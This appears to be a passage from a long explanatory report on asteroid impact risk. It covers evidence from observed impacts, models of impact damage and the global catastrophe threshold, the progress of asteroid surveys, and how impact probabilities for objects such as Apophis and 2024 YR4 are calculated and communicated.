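The Moon is less helpful for the very largest impacts, which the objection concerns. Chapman thought it might take an object 40 kilometres wide to come close to sterilising the Earth's surface. If one hit the Earth every billion years on average, and the Moon was hit a twentieth as often, the expected number of lunar impacts in the past three billion years would be 0.15. There would be an 86% chance that none had occurred. Finding no lunar crater of this kind from that period would therefore rule out, with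 95% confidence, only a rate above about one impact per 50 million years on the Earth. Craters on Mercury and Mars can tighten this limit somewhat.

Telescope surveys of present-day asteroids avoid this bias, because whether an asteroid is now on an orbit that crosses the Earth's has almost nothing to do with whether another one hit the Earth long ago. According to Morrison, astronomers had found essentially all the near-Earth asteroids over 5 kilometres wide by 2004. Impacts by large comets are harder to rule out, because most of these comets are still too far away to see.

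Ćirković and his co-authors also applied their argument to very large volcanic eruptions. Volcanologists can't correct for the effect in the same way, because eruptions on Earth leave no mark on the Moon and there is no census of future eruptions to compare with the geological record.

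## How is the damage an impact would do known?

The third auxiliary claim is that researchers can estimate the damage an impact of a given energy would do. They rely mostly on computer models, since no nuclear test has released much more than 50 megatons and nobody has watched an asteroid dig a large crater. They have checked parts of these models against three well-studied impacts, one on Jupiter and two over Russia.

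### Shoemaker–Levy 9 as an experiment

Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 passed so close to Jupiter in July 1992 that the planet's gravity pulled it apart. In May 1993 astronomers predicted that the fragments would hit Jupiter the following year. They would arrive at about 60 kilometres per second, just beyond the edge of the planet as seen from Earth. Modellers therefore had more than a year to publish forecasts that observers could check.

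Time's *Jupiter's Inferno* reported that astronomers could not agree on how big the fragments were or how powerful the explosions would be. Paul Weissman, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, expected "a cosmic fizzle". He thought each fragment was a loose heap of snowballs, each about 50 metres wide, which Jupiter would pull apart again on the way in. Each snowball would burn up high in the atmosphere, releasing about 30 megatons. Other researchers had predicted explosions of 100,000 megatons.

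A group at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published its forecast eleven days before the first fragment hit Jupiter. In *Watching for Fireballs on Jupiter*, Boslough, Crawford and colleagues (1994) calculated that a fragment more than a kilometre wide would travel deep into the atmosphere and leave a channel of hot gas. The gas would rush back up the channel as a fireball, come into view from the Earth within about a minute and keep rising into the sunlight. They acknowledged that most people expected the fragments to be too small for this.

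They also said that if no fireballs appeared, they would conclude that the fragments were less than about a kilometre wide. The absence of fireballs would therefore have counted against an assumption about size, and they could have kept their simulation. Seeing fireballs would be more informative, because Weissman's account gave no reason to expect them.

The modelling groups also disagreed about depth. For a fragment a kilometre wide, the Sandia group put the explosion about 125 kilometres below the level where Jupiter's air pressure equals the Earth's at sea level. Kevin Zahnle and Mordecai-Mark Mac Low put it at 50 to 100 kilometres, and another group had the fragment releasing energy throughout the range from 100 to 300. Part of the difference came from the limited computing power of the time. The group with the deepest explosions had used eight grid cells across the fragment's radius,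 while a later review, *Lessons from Shoemaker-Levy 9 about Jupiter and Planetary Impacts* (Harrington, de Pater and colleagues, 2004), cites an estimate that a simulation needs about 25 to give stable results.

At least sixteen fragments hit Jupiter between 16 and 22 July 1994, and the fireballs appeared. The Hubble Space Telescope photographed plumes rising about 3,000 kilometres above the clouds, and the Galileo spacecraft, on its way there, recorded the flashes directly. The brightest phase came minutes later, when the debris fell back and heated the upper atmosphere over an area thousands of kilometres wide. This glow outshone the rest of the planet at many wavelengths. The dark particles left behind took several years to disappear.

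Weissman was wrong to expect weak explosions in general, but he was probably right that the fragments were loosely held together. The Sandia group itself later concluded that they were piles of rubble. Some of the impacts were also weak. According to *Earth-based observations of impact phenomena*, none of the fragments that had drifted off the comet's main line by May 1994 produced a significant effect.

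The plumes' heights also surprised the modellers. Heidi Hammel, who led the Hubble observations, recalls that all four plumes seen in profile reached the same height, although she describes their sources as ranging from small to large (Hammel, 2019). The Sandia group had hoped to work out each fragment's mass from the path of its fireball. *Numerical modeling of Shoemaker-Levy 9 impacts as a framework for interpreting observations* (Boslough, Crawford and colleagues, 1995) reports two simulations that show why this failed. Both modelled the same impact, but the second left out all the energy released more than 50 kilometres down. After about a minute the two fireballs were almost identical. A fireball's path therefore reveals how wide a fragment was when it arrived, but not its mass or how deep it went. Zahnle had another explanation for the equal heights, that smaller fragments explode higher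 up and have less air to push aside. Harrington and colleagues thought nobody could choose between the models without knowing what made the plumes visible.

Astronomers had also hoped to detect waves travelling through Jupiter's interior, but found none. Their absence set an upper limit of between 360,000 and 480,000 megatons on the energy of any one impact. The comet's estimated mass implies that the whole series of impacts released nearly 500,000 megatons, and the largest fragment perhaps 190,000.

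These observations confirmed that a large impact throws a hot plume far above the atmosphere. Astronomers also watched falling debris heat Jupiter's atmosphere, which supported a 1990 argument by Jay Melosh and colleagues that debris falling back through the air after the impact at the end of the Cretaceous gave off enough heat to start fires around the world. But Jupiter has no solid surface or forests, so the observations didn't show how much rock dust or smoke an impact on Earth would produce. Modellers may get more chances to test their models, because objects hit Jupiter again in 2009 and 2010, and *Plume Development of the Shoemaker-Levy 9 Comet Impact* (2011) takes this as a sign that such impacts are much more frequent than astronomers had thought.

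### Tunguska and Chelyabinsk

The Tunguska explosion of 1908 felled trees across more than 1,000 square kilometres. Instruments in Europe recorded the pressure wave, and researchers have used those records to estimate an energy of 10 to 20 megatons. When the mineralogist Leonid Kulik reached the site in 1927, he found no crater.

By the early 1990s, modellers could explain why an asteroid can explode in the air. As it descends into thicker air, the pressure on its front grows until it exceeds the strength of the rock. The asteroid breaks, and the fragments spread sideways and push against more air. They slow so abruptly that they release most of their energy along a short stretch of the path, much as in an explosion. In 1993 Christopher Chyba and colleagues calculated that a stony asteroid about 60 metres wide would explode at roughly the height of the Tunguska blast, while a comet of the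 same energy would explode higher than that. From such models, Morrison and colleagues concluded that stony asteroids become dangerous at a width of about 50 metres. A stony asteroid would have to be 200 to 300 metres wide to reach the ground as a single mass and dig a crater.

They estimated the area of destruction from Tunguska and from nuclear explosions. If *Y* is the energy in megatons, the area in square kilometres is

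*A* = 100 *Y*^(2/3)

At 100 megatons, *Y*^(2/3) is 21.5, so the area is 2,150 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 26 kilometres. At the world's average population density, a Tunguska-sized explosion would kill about 14,000 people, although most such explosions would happen over uninhabited places.

After successfully modelling the impact on Jupiter, Mark Boslough and David Crawford ran similar simulations of Tunguska. An asteroid is still moving fast when it explodes, so its fireball continues downwards and does more damage on the ground than a nearly stationary bomb of the same energy. In 2007 they concluded that an explosion of only 3 to 5 megatons could have felled the forest. Other modellers still favour larger figures.

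The dispute affects how often people should expect another Tunguska. An explosion of about 4 megatons requires an asteroid 40 metres wide, and one of 14 megatons requires an asteroid 60 metres wide. Extrapolating from the current impact rate for 140-metre objects gives about one impact every 1,000 years for asteroids over 40 metres wide, and about one every 3,000 years for those over 60 metres. Morrison and colleagues had expected a Tunguska-like event every few centuries.

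Scientists have much better records of the impact at Chelyabinsk. On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 19 metres wide entered the atmosphere at 19 kilometres per second. It came from the direction of the Sun, and no telescope had detected it. It released about 0.5 megatons, mostly around 30 kilometres up. The flash drew people to their windows, and the shock wave arrived more than a minute later. The blast damaged more than 7,000 buildings. About 1,500 people sought medical help, mainly for cuts from broken glass, but nobody died.

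Satellites, seismometers, low-frequency sound detectors and dashboard cameras all recorded the event, so researchers could calculate its energy in several ways, and the results agreed well. Peter Brown and colleagues then found that the usual formulas, which are taken from nuclear weapons, overestimated the damage. A bomb releases its energy at one point, whereas this asteroid spread its energy along a shallow path many kilometres long. Boslough and Crawford's work on Tunguska suggests that the formulas underestimate the damage from explosions nearer the ground. Nuclear formulas may therefore exaggerate the danger from small asteroids that explode high up and understate it for somewhat larger ones.

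Morrison and colleagues had written in 1993 that there was "virtually no risk" below 10 megatons. They were considering deaths, and Chelyabinsk caused none, but it injured more than a thousand people, and their approach did not cover injuries. Brown's group also reviewed two decades of airbursts and concluded that objects tens of metres wide might hit ten times as often as other methods implied. Astronomers still have no agreed explanation for this excess of fireballs.

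### Waves from impacts at sea

Estimates for ocean impacts have changed more because nobody has observed one to check them against. In 1993, Morrison and colleagues used calculations in which a wave 5 metres high in the open ocean could break at a height of around 100 metres and flood a flat coast 22 kilometres inland. They estimated that tsunamis were a greater danger than blast for any impact above about 1,000 megatons.

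By 2005 other modellers had found that even large impact tsunamis were unlikely to flood more than a few kilometres inland. Morrison reported that tsunamis still threatened about five times as many people as land impacts by asteroids less than a kilometre across, but that a warning could let most of them escape. In *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues (2019) rate the average tsunami risk as low compared with other effects. Better models thus lowered the estimated danger considerably, without any new impact.

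### Where the threshold came from

Blast alone would not threaten civilisation. By the formula above, an impact of 100,000 megatons would destroy buildings within 260 kilometres, an area covering less than a thousandth of the Earth's surface. It would have to change the climate to kill large numbers of people on other continents.

A large impact on land vaporises and crushes rock, and the plume carries the finest dust into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. Burning vegetation adds soot, and some rocks release sulphur, which forms droplets. All three block sunlight. Morrison and colleagues thought that if the surface cooled by a few degrees for many months, crop yields would fall sharply. Few countries store a year's supply of food, so mass starvation would follow, and economic and political systems might collapse. They said they did not know how closely these effects were linked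 or how well societies would cope.

In their papers from this period, Clark Chapman and David Morrison defined a global catastrophe as an impact that would destroy crops and kill more than a quarter of the world's population, which is far short of extinction. They chose this fraction as a definition and did not derive it from a model of famine.

The estimate of the energy required came from Brian Toon and colleagues, who published the full analysis in 1997. They calculated how much dust less than a thousandth of a millimetre across would reach the stratosphere, then how much light it would block. This blocking is usually measured as optical depth. At an optical depth of 1, about 37% of direct sunlight gets through, and each further unit lets through about 37% of what remains, although scattered light makes up some of the loss. They expected an optical depth of about 1 at 100,000 megatons,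 with effects like those of the eruption of Tambora in 1815. At a million megatons, they expected an optical depth of about 10. Less than 1% of sunlight would then reach the ground, and the loss of light would be enough to cause freezing and crop failure around the world. They called the range between these energies a "grey area".

Morrison and colleagues adopted a nominal threshold of 500,000 megatons, which lies in that grey area and is about the total energy of the impacts on Jupiter. They gave a range of 50,000 to 5 million megatons, and thought the threshold could be as low as 20,000. The main range corresponds to stony asteroids from just under 1 kilometre to just under 4 kilometres in diameter.

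The nominal figure has tended to rise. Chapman and Morrison used 1.5 kilometres in 1994, and Morrison used 2 kilometres in 2005. The US National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gave a best estimate of 3 kilometres.

*Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (Boslough, 2019) describes how Chapman and Morrison estimated deaths from impacts in their 1994 paper. They used nuclear data for smaller impacts, assumed that impacts above the threshold would kill at least a quarter of humanity, and joined the two into a "kill curve". They then multiplied the deaths at each size by the frequency of impacts of that size, and got a long-run average of 3,000 deaths a year. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. A quarter of the population in 1994 was about 1.4 billion people, and one such impact every 500,000 years averages 2,800 deaths a year.

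The threshold now contributes far more uncertainty than the asteroid census does. Nesvorný and colleagues' count of kilometre-wide asteroids is uncertain by about 7%. But today's census implies an impact above the threshold about every 500,000 years if the threshold is 0.9 kilometres, and about every 19 million years if it is 4 kilometres. If each such impact killed a quarter of today's population, the long-run average before any search would be 4,000 deaths a year with the lower threshold and about 110 with the higher one.

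Mathias and colleagues describe the model of global effects that NASA's advisers used in 2003 and 2017 as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". They varied the energy at which worldwide effects begin and how steeply the harm rises above that energy, and found that the starting energy mattered most. Boslough had made a similar admission about the National Academies' estimate of 91 deaths a year, saying in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* that about half of those deaths came from impacts above an "assumed" threshold.

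### Simulating an impact by an asteroid the size of Bennu

Climate scientists can now model in much more detail how dust from an impact would cool the climate and affect plant growth. In *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, Dai and Timmermann (2025) simulated the impact of an asteroid like Bennu, which is about 500 metres wide and has an estimated 1-in-2,700 chance of hitting the Earth in 2182. Their model couples the atmosphere, its chemistry, the oceans, land plants, crops and plankton. In it, they added dust to the stratosphere over half the globe, centred 50 kilometres up, and followed the effects for four years.

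They could not measure how much dust such an impact would produce, so they took an upper estimate for a kilometre-wide asteroid and scaled it down according to asteroid mass. Other researchers had extrapolated that estimate, 1 billion tonnes, from the debris layer at the end of the Cretaceous. The energies in the table come from the formula for a stony asteroid arriving at 20 kilometres per second.

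| Dust (million tonnes) | Asteroid width | Energy (megatons) | Greatest global cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 465 m | 6,500 | 1.6 °C |
| 200 | 586 m | 13,000 | 2.7 °C |
| 300 | 671 m | 20,000 | 3.4 °C |
| 400 | 739 m | 26,000 | 4.0 °C |

In the 400-million-tonne case, sunlight absorbed at the surface fell by 28%, global rainfall by 15% and ozone by 32%. Plant growth on land fell by as much as 36%. World crop yields dropped by about half in late spring and early summer, mostly because of losses in East Asia, but rose in some autumns. Plankton growth fell by 25% but recovered within months, and iron in the dust then fed blooms of diatoms that might ease a food shortage. Most of the dust was gone after two years, but the cooling lasted more than four years.

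The asteroid in the largest case is 739 metres wide and has more than three times the mass of one 500 metres wide, about the size of Bennu. Interpolating between the first two rows gives a cooling of about 1.9 °C for an asteroid of Bennu's size. That is still severe, and hard to reconcile with the threshold estimates from the 1990s. Toon's group had expected an optical depth near 1 at 100,000 megatons, while Dai and Timmermann obtained a peak of about 2 from an asteroid with roughly a quarter of that energy. If their dust estimate is right, asteroids well under a kilometre wide could cause the few degrees of cooling that Morrison and colleagues thought sufficient for large-scale famine.

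The dust estimate is the weak point. It is an upper limit on the particles that form when vaporised rock condenses, extrapolated from an impact about a thousand times more massive. Nobody has observed this process at the smaller scale or simulated it in detail. How long dust stays in the atmosphere also depends on how much of it there is. In simulations of the end-Cretaceous impact, the particles were so crowded that they stuck together, and 99% fell out within three months. In the smaller cases, nearly 90% of the dust stayed up for almost a year.

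Dai and Timmermann made the result milder by leaving out soot and sulphur, which would deepen and prolong the cooling. The impact of a one-kilometre asteroid could produce up to 28 million tonnes of soot, about as much as in a simulated war between India and Pakistan that cooled the world by about 4 °C. They could not test the traditional threshold directly, because their model became unstable above 500 million tonnes of dust, half the upper estimate for an asteroid of that size.

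The simulations covered only impacts on land, but about 70% of the Earth's surface is sea. An asteroid of this size that hit the deep ocean would throw up mostly water vapour, which could damage the ozone layer for years but would not darken the sky in the same way.

### Baum's objection and the case for searching

Boslough calls the threshold "fuzzy in addition to being uncertain" because damage depends on location as well as energy. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* uses simulations of soot from hydrocarbon-rich rocks to estimate that an asteroid as large as the one that ended the Cretaceous would have caused a mass extinction at only about 13% of possible sites. The figure depends on soot being the main cause of the extinction, which is disputed by researchers who think dust was the main cause.

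*Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (Baum, 2018) argues that there may be no such threshold. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, surveyed the literature and found that it concentrated on physical and environmental effects, although researchers recognised the human consequences as a major uncertainty. Researchers understand direct injuries fairly well but know much less about what people would do after a bad harvest, and using a sharp threshold hides how little they know about this.

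He proposes policy boundaries instead of a threshold. These are sizes above which a cautious government should treat an impact as potentially global in its effects. He suggests 100 metres for environmental effects, and 1 metre for accidental nuclear war because a military might mistake an exploding asteroid for an attack. Morrison and colleagues had also discussed this danger, but found no public record that such an explosion had ever increased tension between states. Metre-sized objects hit about once a month, and almost none will be found in advance, so a better remedy is to give nuclear-armed states prompt data on fireballs. The 100-metre boundary is more a judgement about caution than a finding about damage, since an asteroid of that size carries energy equivalent to only about 65 megatons of TNT.

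Baum's general point is sound. The cooling after Tambora offers some evidence about the effects of bad harvests, since it led to famine in parts of Europe and Asia without causing civilisation to collapse. But that cooling was milder than in any of the simulations above, and modern societies are different. They can ship grain across oceans, but they also depend on trade that governments might halt in a crisis.

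The usual reply is that the search is worth its cost wherever the threshold lies, which is largely right for large asteroids. NASA was spending about $3 million a year on the survey in the early 2000s, so twenty years would cost $60 million. Suppose the threshold is 4 kilometres, near the top of the range, and the survey finds 90% of the asteroids above it. If engineers could deflect any that were going to hit, the survey would prevent about 10,000 expected deaths over a century, at roughly $6,000 each. Rich countries often spend several million dollars to prevent a death. But Boslough notes that governments turn down cheaper opportunities, and that the European Union had cut back sea rescues that saved people for about $1,000 each.

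The reply is weaker for smaller asteroids, which are more numerous and need larger telescopes to find. Morrison wrote in 2005 that extending the search to them was "not equally obvious", since NASA's advisers expected land impacts below a kilometre to kill only a few dozen people a year on average. But the advisers assumed these impacts would have no worldwide effects. An asteroid over 500 metres wide hits Earth about every 150,000 years. If each impact caused a famine that killed 1% of today's population, the average would be around 550 deaths a year.

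Baum concludes that greater uncertainty calls for a more aggressive effort to reduce the risk. The case for finding asteroids between about 300 metres and a kilometre wide depends heavily on whether he is right. Better models of the plume could make the dust estimate more precise, and climate scientists can check simulated cooling against the effects of volcanic eruptions. No comparable test exists for the claim, also part of the warning, that a worldwide crop failure would bring down civilisation.

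## What has the search found, and can a single impact be forecast?

Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path without knowing how much damage an impact would do. The fourth auxiliary claim is that they can forecast a single impact, or rule one out, by tracking an asteroid's orbit, which requires finding the asteroid first.

### How much of the population astronomers have found

By August 2025 astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide and estimated that 50 more remained, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). They had found about 95% of the asteroids of that size, above the 90% goal set in 1998. SpaceRef's *NEO News Survey status 20 Jan 2001* (2001) noted that by the end of 2000 astronomers had found more than half the asteroids needed to reach that goal but had not yet done half the work.

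Astronomers have already found 874 of these asteroids, more than the 830 that Nesvorný and colleagues estimate exist in total, though the difference is within their margin of error. NASA probably assigns some of the asteroids a larger diameter than Nesvorný's team does. By either count, few remain to be found.

The search for near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres wide is about half done. NASA counted 11,373 of these and estimated that 14,000 remained, which makes the catalogue 45% complete. If the total is 20,000, as Nesvorný and colleagues think, it is 57% complete. Astronomers have found only a small fraction of the smaller asteroids. They knew of 40,792 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes in early 2026, according to ESA's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026), and there may be 6.5 million over 10 metres wide.

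Two telescopes should speed up the search. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, in Chile, began work in 2025 and repeatedly photographs the whole southern sky. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, will operate about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, towards the Sun. Its main objective is to find most of the objects over 140 metres within five years (Mainzer, 2023). Τα Νέα's *Σοκάρει η NASA* (2026) reports that NASA hopes to reach 90% within a decade. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a history written for NASA, Borzych (2025) puts NEO Surveyor's launch no earlier than September 2027 and expects the two telescopes to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys have. The launch may be delayed again. In 2025, NASA's Inspector General found that a shortage of money had already delayed NEO Surveyor and that its estimated cost had risen from $1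 billion to $1.6 billion (The Washington Times, 2026).

### Why finding a harmless asteroid lowers the risk

Finding an asteroid doesn't alter its path. The estimated risk falls because it depends on what astronomers know.

On today's figures, the chance of an impact by an asteroid over a kilometre wide in a given century was 1 in 6,400 before any search. If astronomers find 90% of these asteroids and calculate that none will hit in the next hundred years, the chance for that century falls to 1 in 64,000. If they find 95% and rule them all out, it falls to 1 in 128,000. Both figures assume that each undiscovered asteroid is as likely to hit as the average one was before the search.

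The search could instead have raised the estimated risk to nearly 100%, because there was a chance of about 1 in 7,100 that one of the asteroids in that 90% was on course to hit within the century. Averaged over both outcomes, the estimated risk is the same after the search as before it. A search therefore saves lives only if people can act on what it finds, by deflecting the asteroid or moving out of the way.

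An asteroid over 140 metres wide hits Earth about once every 20,000 years, so before any search the chance of an impact in a given century was 1 in 200. Showing that 45% of these asteroids won't hit lowers the chance to about 1 in 360, and showing it for 90% would lower it to 1 in 2,000. NASA has claimed that completing the 140-metre catalogue would remove 99% of the risk to people from undetected asteroids. The risk to people can fall faster than the number of missing asteroids because the largest are the easiest to find and would kill the most people. But the 99% figure depends on estimates of the damage at each size, which are much less certain than the number of asteroids.

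The example also assumes that the undiscovered asteroids are typical, but some are undiscovered because their orbits make them hard to find. ESA's *Discovery Statistics* lists small objects and those inside the Earth's orbit as the hardest to find. Ruling out an impact also holds only for a limited period. Each close pass by a planet magnifies small errors in an asteroid's calculated orbit, so astronomers usually forecast impacts for only about a century ahead.

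The search helps least with long-period comets because they appear so late. If comets add a quarter to today's asteroid impact rate, which is the upper limit Morrison and colleagues gave, the chance of a comet impact is about 1 in 26,000 per century. That was a small part of the total risk before the search began, but it is two and a half times the asteroid risk that remains once astronomers have ruled out impacts by 90% of the asteroids.

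### From an uncertain orbit to a probability

A single image shows the direction of an asteroid but not its distance. Astronomers measure its position against the background stars in many images, each time with a small error, and a computer finds the orbit that best fits the measurements. Six numbers define the orbit: three for the asteroid's position at a chosen moment and three for its velocity. Because of the measurement errors, many slightly different orbits fit almost as well, so the computer also calculates how far off each number could be and how the errors in the six numbers are correlated.

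To estimate the probability of an impact, researchers draw thousands of possible orbits from the range that fits the observations, choosing the better-fitting ones more often. They follow each orbit forward under the gravity of the Sun, the planets and the Moon, and the share that end in a collision is the impact probability. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) applies this method to an asteroid about 60 metres wide that in mid-2025 had a small chance of hitting the Moon on 22 December 2032. Of 10,000 possible orbits, 426 hit the Moon, a probability of 4.26%. A separate calculation in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) produced 410 hits, or 4.1%. With samples of this size, random sampling alone could easily produce that difference.

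Sampling is slow when the probability is tiny, since estimating a one-in-a-million chance requires sampling millions of orbits. NASA's automated monitoring system, Sentry, uses a faster method.

The possible orbits don't spread out evenly in all directions. Astronomers usually know the plane of an asteroid's orbit well but are less sure how far along the orbit it will be on a given date. By 2032 the possible positions of 2024 YR4 therefore formed a long, thin track, and the calculation becomes simple enough to do by hand. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the numbers. In mid-2025 the best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 kilometres from the Earth along this track, with a standard error of 23,000. To hit the Moon, it had to cross between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres. The near edge of that stretch was 8,500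 kilometres from the best estimate and the far edge 11,130. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability is

*P* = Φ(11,130 / 23,000) − Φ(8,500 / 23,000) = 0.686 − 0.644 = 0.042

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than *x* standard errors above its average. The result, 4.2%, agrees with both sampling calculations.

The same formula explains why an impact probability often rises before it falls to zero. Suppose new observations keep shrinking the standard error but leave the best estimate unchanged.

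| Standard error | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 11,500 km | 6.3% |
| 5,750 km | 4.3% |
| 2,875 km | 0.15% |
| 720 km | Practically zero |

At first, better observations mostly rule out paths far from the best estimate. The paths that hit the Moon remain possible, so they make up a larger share of the remaining paths. As the range of possible paths narrows further, it no longer includes the Moon.

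A well-calibrated forecast should behave this way, though it can look like a warning that gets worse and then collapses. If astronomers give a hundred different asteroids a 3% chance of impact, about three should reach 100% and the rest should drop to zero, often after a temporary rise.

### Two false alarms and two scales

In March 1998 Brian Marsden, who directed the Minor Planet Center, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass about 46,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre in October 2028, and that he could not quite exclude a collision. The asteroid was thought to be more than a kilometre wide. Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), calculated from the same observations that the chance of an impact was practically zero. The track of possible positions was more than a million kilometres long, but so thin that it passed the Earth without touching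 it. A day after the announcement, astronomers found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which raised the predicted distance to about 950,000 kilometres.

Marsden published an orbit and a worrying remark before anyone had calculated the probability of an impact. He later argued, correctly, that the publicity had led people to the old photographs, but a message to colleagues might have worked just as well.

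Astronomers also lacked an agreed way to tell the public how serious a forecast was. At a 1999 conference in Turin, they adopted a scale developed by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Torino scale combines the probability of an impact with its energy in a whole number from 0 to 10. Level 1 covers routine discoveries that pose no unusual danger. An asteroid with at least a 1% chance of hitting is rated level 3 if it could cause local destruction and level 4 if it could devastate a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain.

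Apophis briefly reached level 4 in December 2004, still the highest rating any asteroid has received, according to Universe Today's *Will YR4 Hit the Moon?*. Its chance of hitting the Earth on 13 April 2029 peaked at 2.7%. Within days, astronomers found the asteroid in images that the Spacewatch telescope had taken three months before its discovery. The longer record of observations ruled out an impact in 2029, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026).

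An impact in 2036 remained possible. The Earth's gravity will bend the path of Apophis when it passes in 2029, and if the asteroid went through a particular region about 600 metres wide, called a keyhole, it would hit the Earth seven years later. Further observations, including radar measurements, ruled out the 2036 impact in 2013, and by 2021 they had ruled out any impact for at least a century.

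Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid with the background risk from all the others. If *P* is its impact probability, *T* the number of years until the impact and *f* the yearly rate of impacts with at least as much energy, its rating is

*PS* = log₁₀(*P* / *fT*), with *f* = 0.03 *E*^(−0.8)

where *E* is the energy in megatons. A rating of 0 means that the asteroid is as likely to hit by that date as an unknown one of the same energy or more. A rating of −2 means that it is a hundred times less likely.

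In February 2025, 2024 YR4's estimated chance of hitting the Earth 7.8 years later peaked at 3.1%. At the expected impact speed of 17 kilometres per second, a stony asteroid 60 metres wide would release about 10 megatons. For this energy, the formula gives a background rate of 0.0048 impacts a year, or one every 210 years. The background risk over those 7.8 years is therefore 3.7%, slightly higher than the asteroid's 3.1%, and the rating is about −0.1.

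But in slides presented that month, Davide Farnocchia of JPL estimated the average interval between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years (*Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, 2025). With that interval, the rating would be +1.3, and the asteroid would be about twenty times as likely to hit as an unknown one. The formula overstates how often small asteroids hit, so it understates how unusual a threat from one of them is.

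### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Three centres (NASA's at JPL, ESA's near Rome and the Italian service NEODyS) soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. The table gives JPL's probabilities where the centres differed, mostly as Borzych reports them.

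| Date | Could hit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Earth | About 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | Earth | 0.55% |
| 28 January 2025 | Earth | 1.2% |
| 6 February 2025 | Earth | 1.9% |
| 18 February 2025 | Earth | 3.1% |
| 20 February 2025 | Earth | Below 1% |
| June 2025 | Moon | About 4% |
| February 2026 | Moon | Practically zero |

The probability passed 1% on 27 January, which raised the asteroid to level 3 on the Torino scale. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies endorsed by the United Nations, issued its first formal warning outside an exercise.

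Farnocchia had already simulated how the forecast might develop, and on 4 February he showed that the probability could exceed 20% in the worst case but would most likely end up below 0.1%. He also reasoned that if an asteroid of this size hits every 5,000 years, and one in a hundred asteroids that reach a 1% impact probability hits, astronomers should expect an alarm like this about every 50 years.

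The peak of 3.1% was less precise than it looked. The full Moon had prevented observations for about a week, and the new calculation added only one measurement from each of two telescopes. ESA's centre calculated 2.8% from the available data, and NEODyS 2.3%. The centres gave different weights to the observations, some of which came without error estimates. Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer (2025) point out in *Reweighting the Observations* that such choices can strongly affect the calculated orbit.

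Astronomers then tracked the asteroid with larger telescopes as it faded, and the range of possible paths no longer included the Earth. It still included the Moon, and the chance of a lunar impact rose to about 4%. By then the asteroid was too faint for telescopes on the ground, and it would not be visible to them again until 2028.

The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, half a standard error from its predicted position. It was the faintest near-Earth object ever detected. In the numbers used above, the estimate moved from 269,000 to 280,610 kilometres, and the standard error shrank from 23,000 to 720. The Moon's stretch of the track was now 28 standard errors away. De Wit and colleagues calculate that the asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

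While the estimated chance of a lunar impact was still about 4%, Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, reported what seemed to be very faint images of the asteroid from 2016. If the images do show the asteroid, it will pass the Moon at 22,001 kilometres, give or take 49. This agrees reasonably well with the Webb result, and observations in 2028 should show whether Deen and Lam found the right object.

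The episode could have lasted longer. A similar asteroid only 10 metres wide would have become too faint for ground telescopes in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting the Earth was still above 1%. De Wit and colleagues expect more such cases as surveys find smaller objects. But according to Lance Benner, a radar astronomer at JPL, the radar telescope at Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, would probably have ended the alarm early if it had not collapsed in 2020.

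### Forecasts of actual impacts

Apophis and 2024 YR4 are poor evidence that the impact probabilities were right. If their peak values of 2.7% and 3.1% were both correct, there was a 94% chance that neither would hit, and that chance would be even higher if the true probabilities were lower. Small asteroids are a much stronger test because some of them do hit.

On 6 October 2008 Richard Kowalski, of the Catalina Sky Survey, discovered an asteroid about 4 metres wide, later named 2008 TC3. Within hours astronomers calculated that it was certain to hit the Earth, and JPL forecast that it would enter the atmosphere over northern Sudan at about 02:46 universal time the next morning. American satellites recorded the explosion there within a minute of that time. Peter Jenniskens, an astronomer, and Muawia Shaddad, of the University of Khartoum, later led students along the calculated path and collected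 about 600 meteorites, the first ever recovered from an asteroid that had been found in space and whose impact had been forecast.

| Asteroid | Warning | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 TC3 | 20 hours | Northern Sudan, about 02:46 | Northern Sudan, within a minute |
| 2018 LA | 8 hours | Somewhere between southern Africa and New Guinea | Botswana |
| 2023 CX1 | 7 hours | Northern France, about 03:00 | Normandy, 02:59 |
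| 2024 BX1 | Under 3 hours | West of Berlin, 00:32 | West of Berlin, within a minute |

The forecast for 2018 LA was so vague because astronomers had tracked the asteroid only briefly by then. Images from ATLAS later narrowed the range. Searchers have since found meteorites from all four asteroids.

Astronomers detected four small asteroids before they hit Earth in 2024 but none in 2025, according to ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026). Satellites record far more impacts every year, mostly by objects around a metre wide, so most impacts still come without warning.

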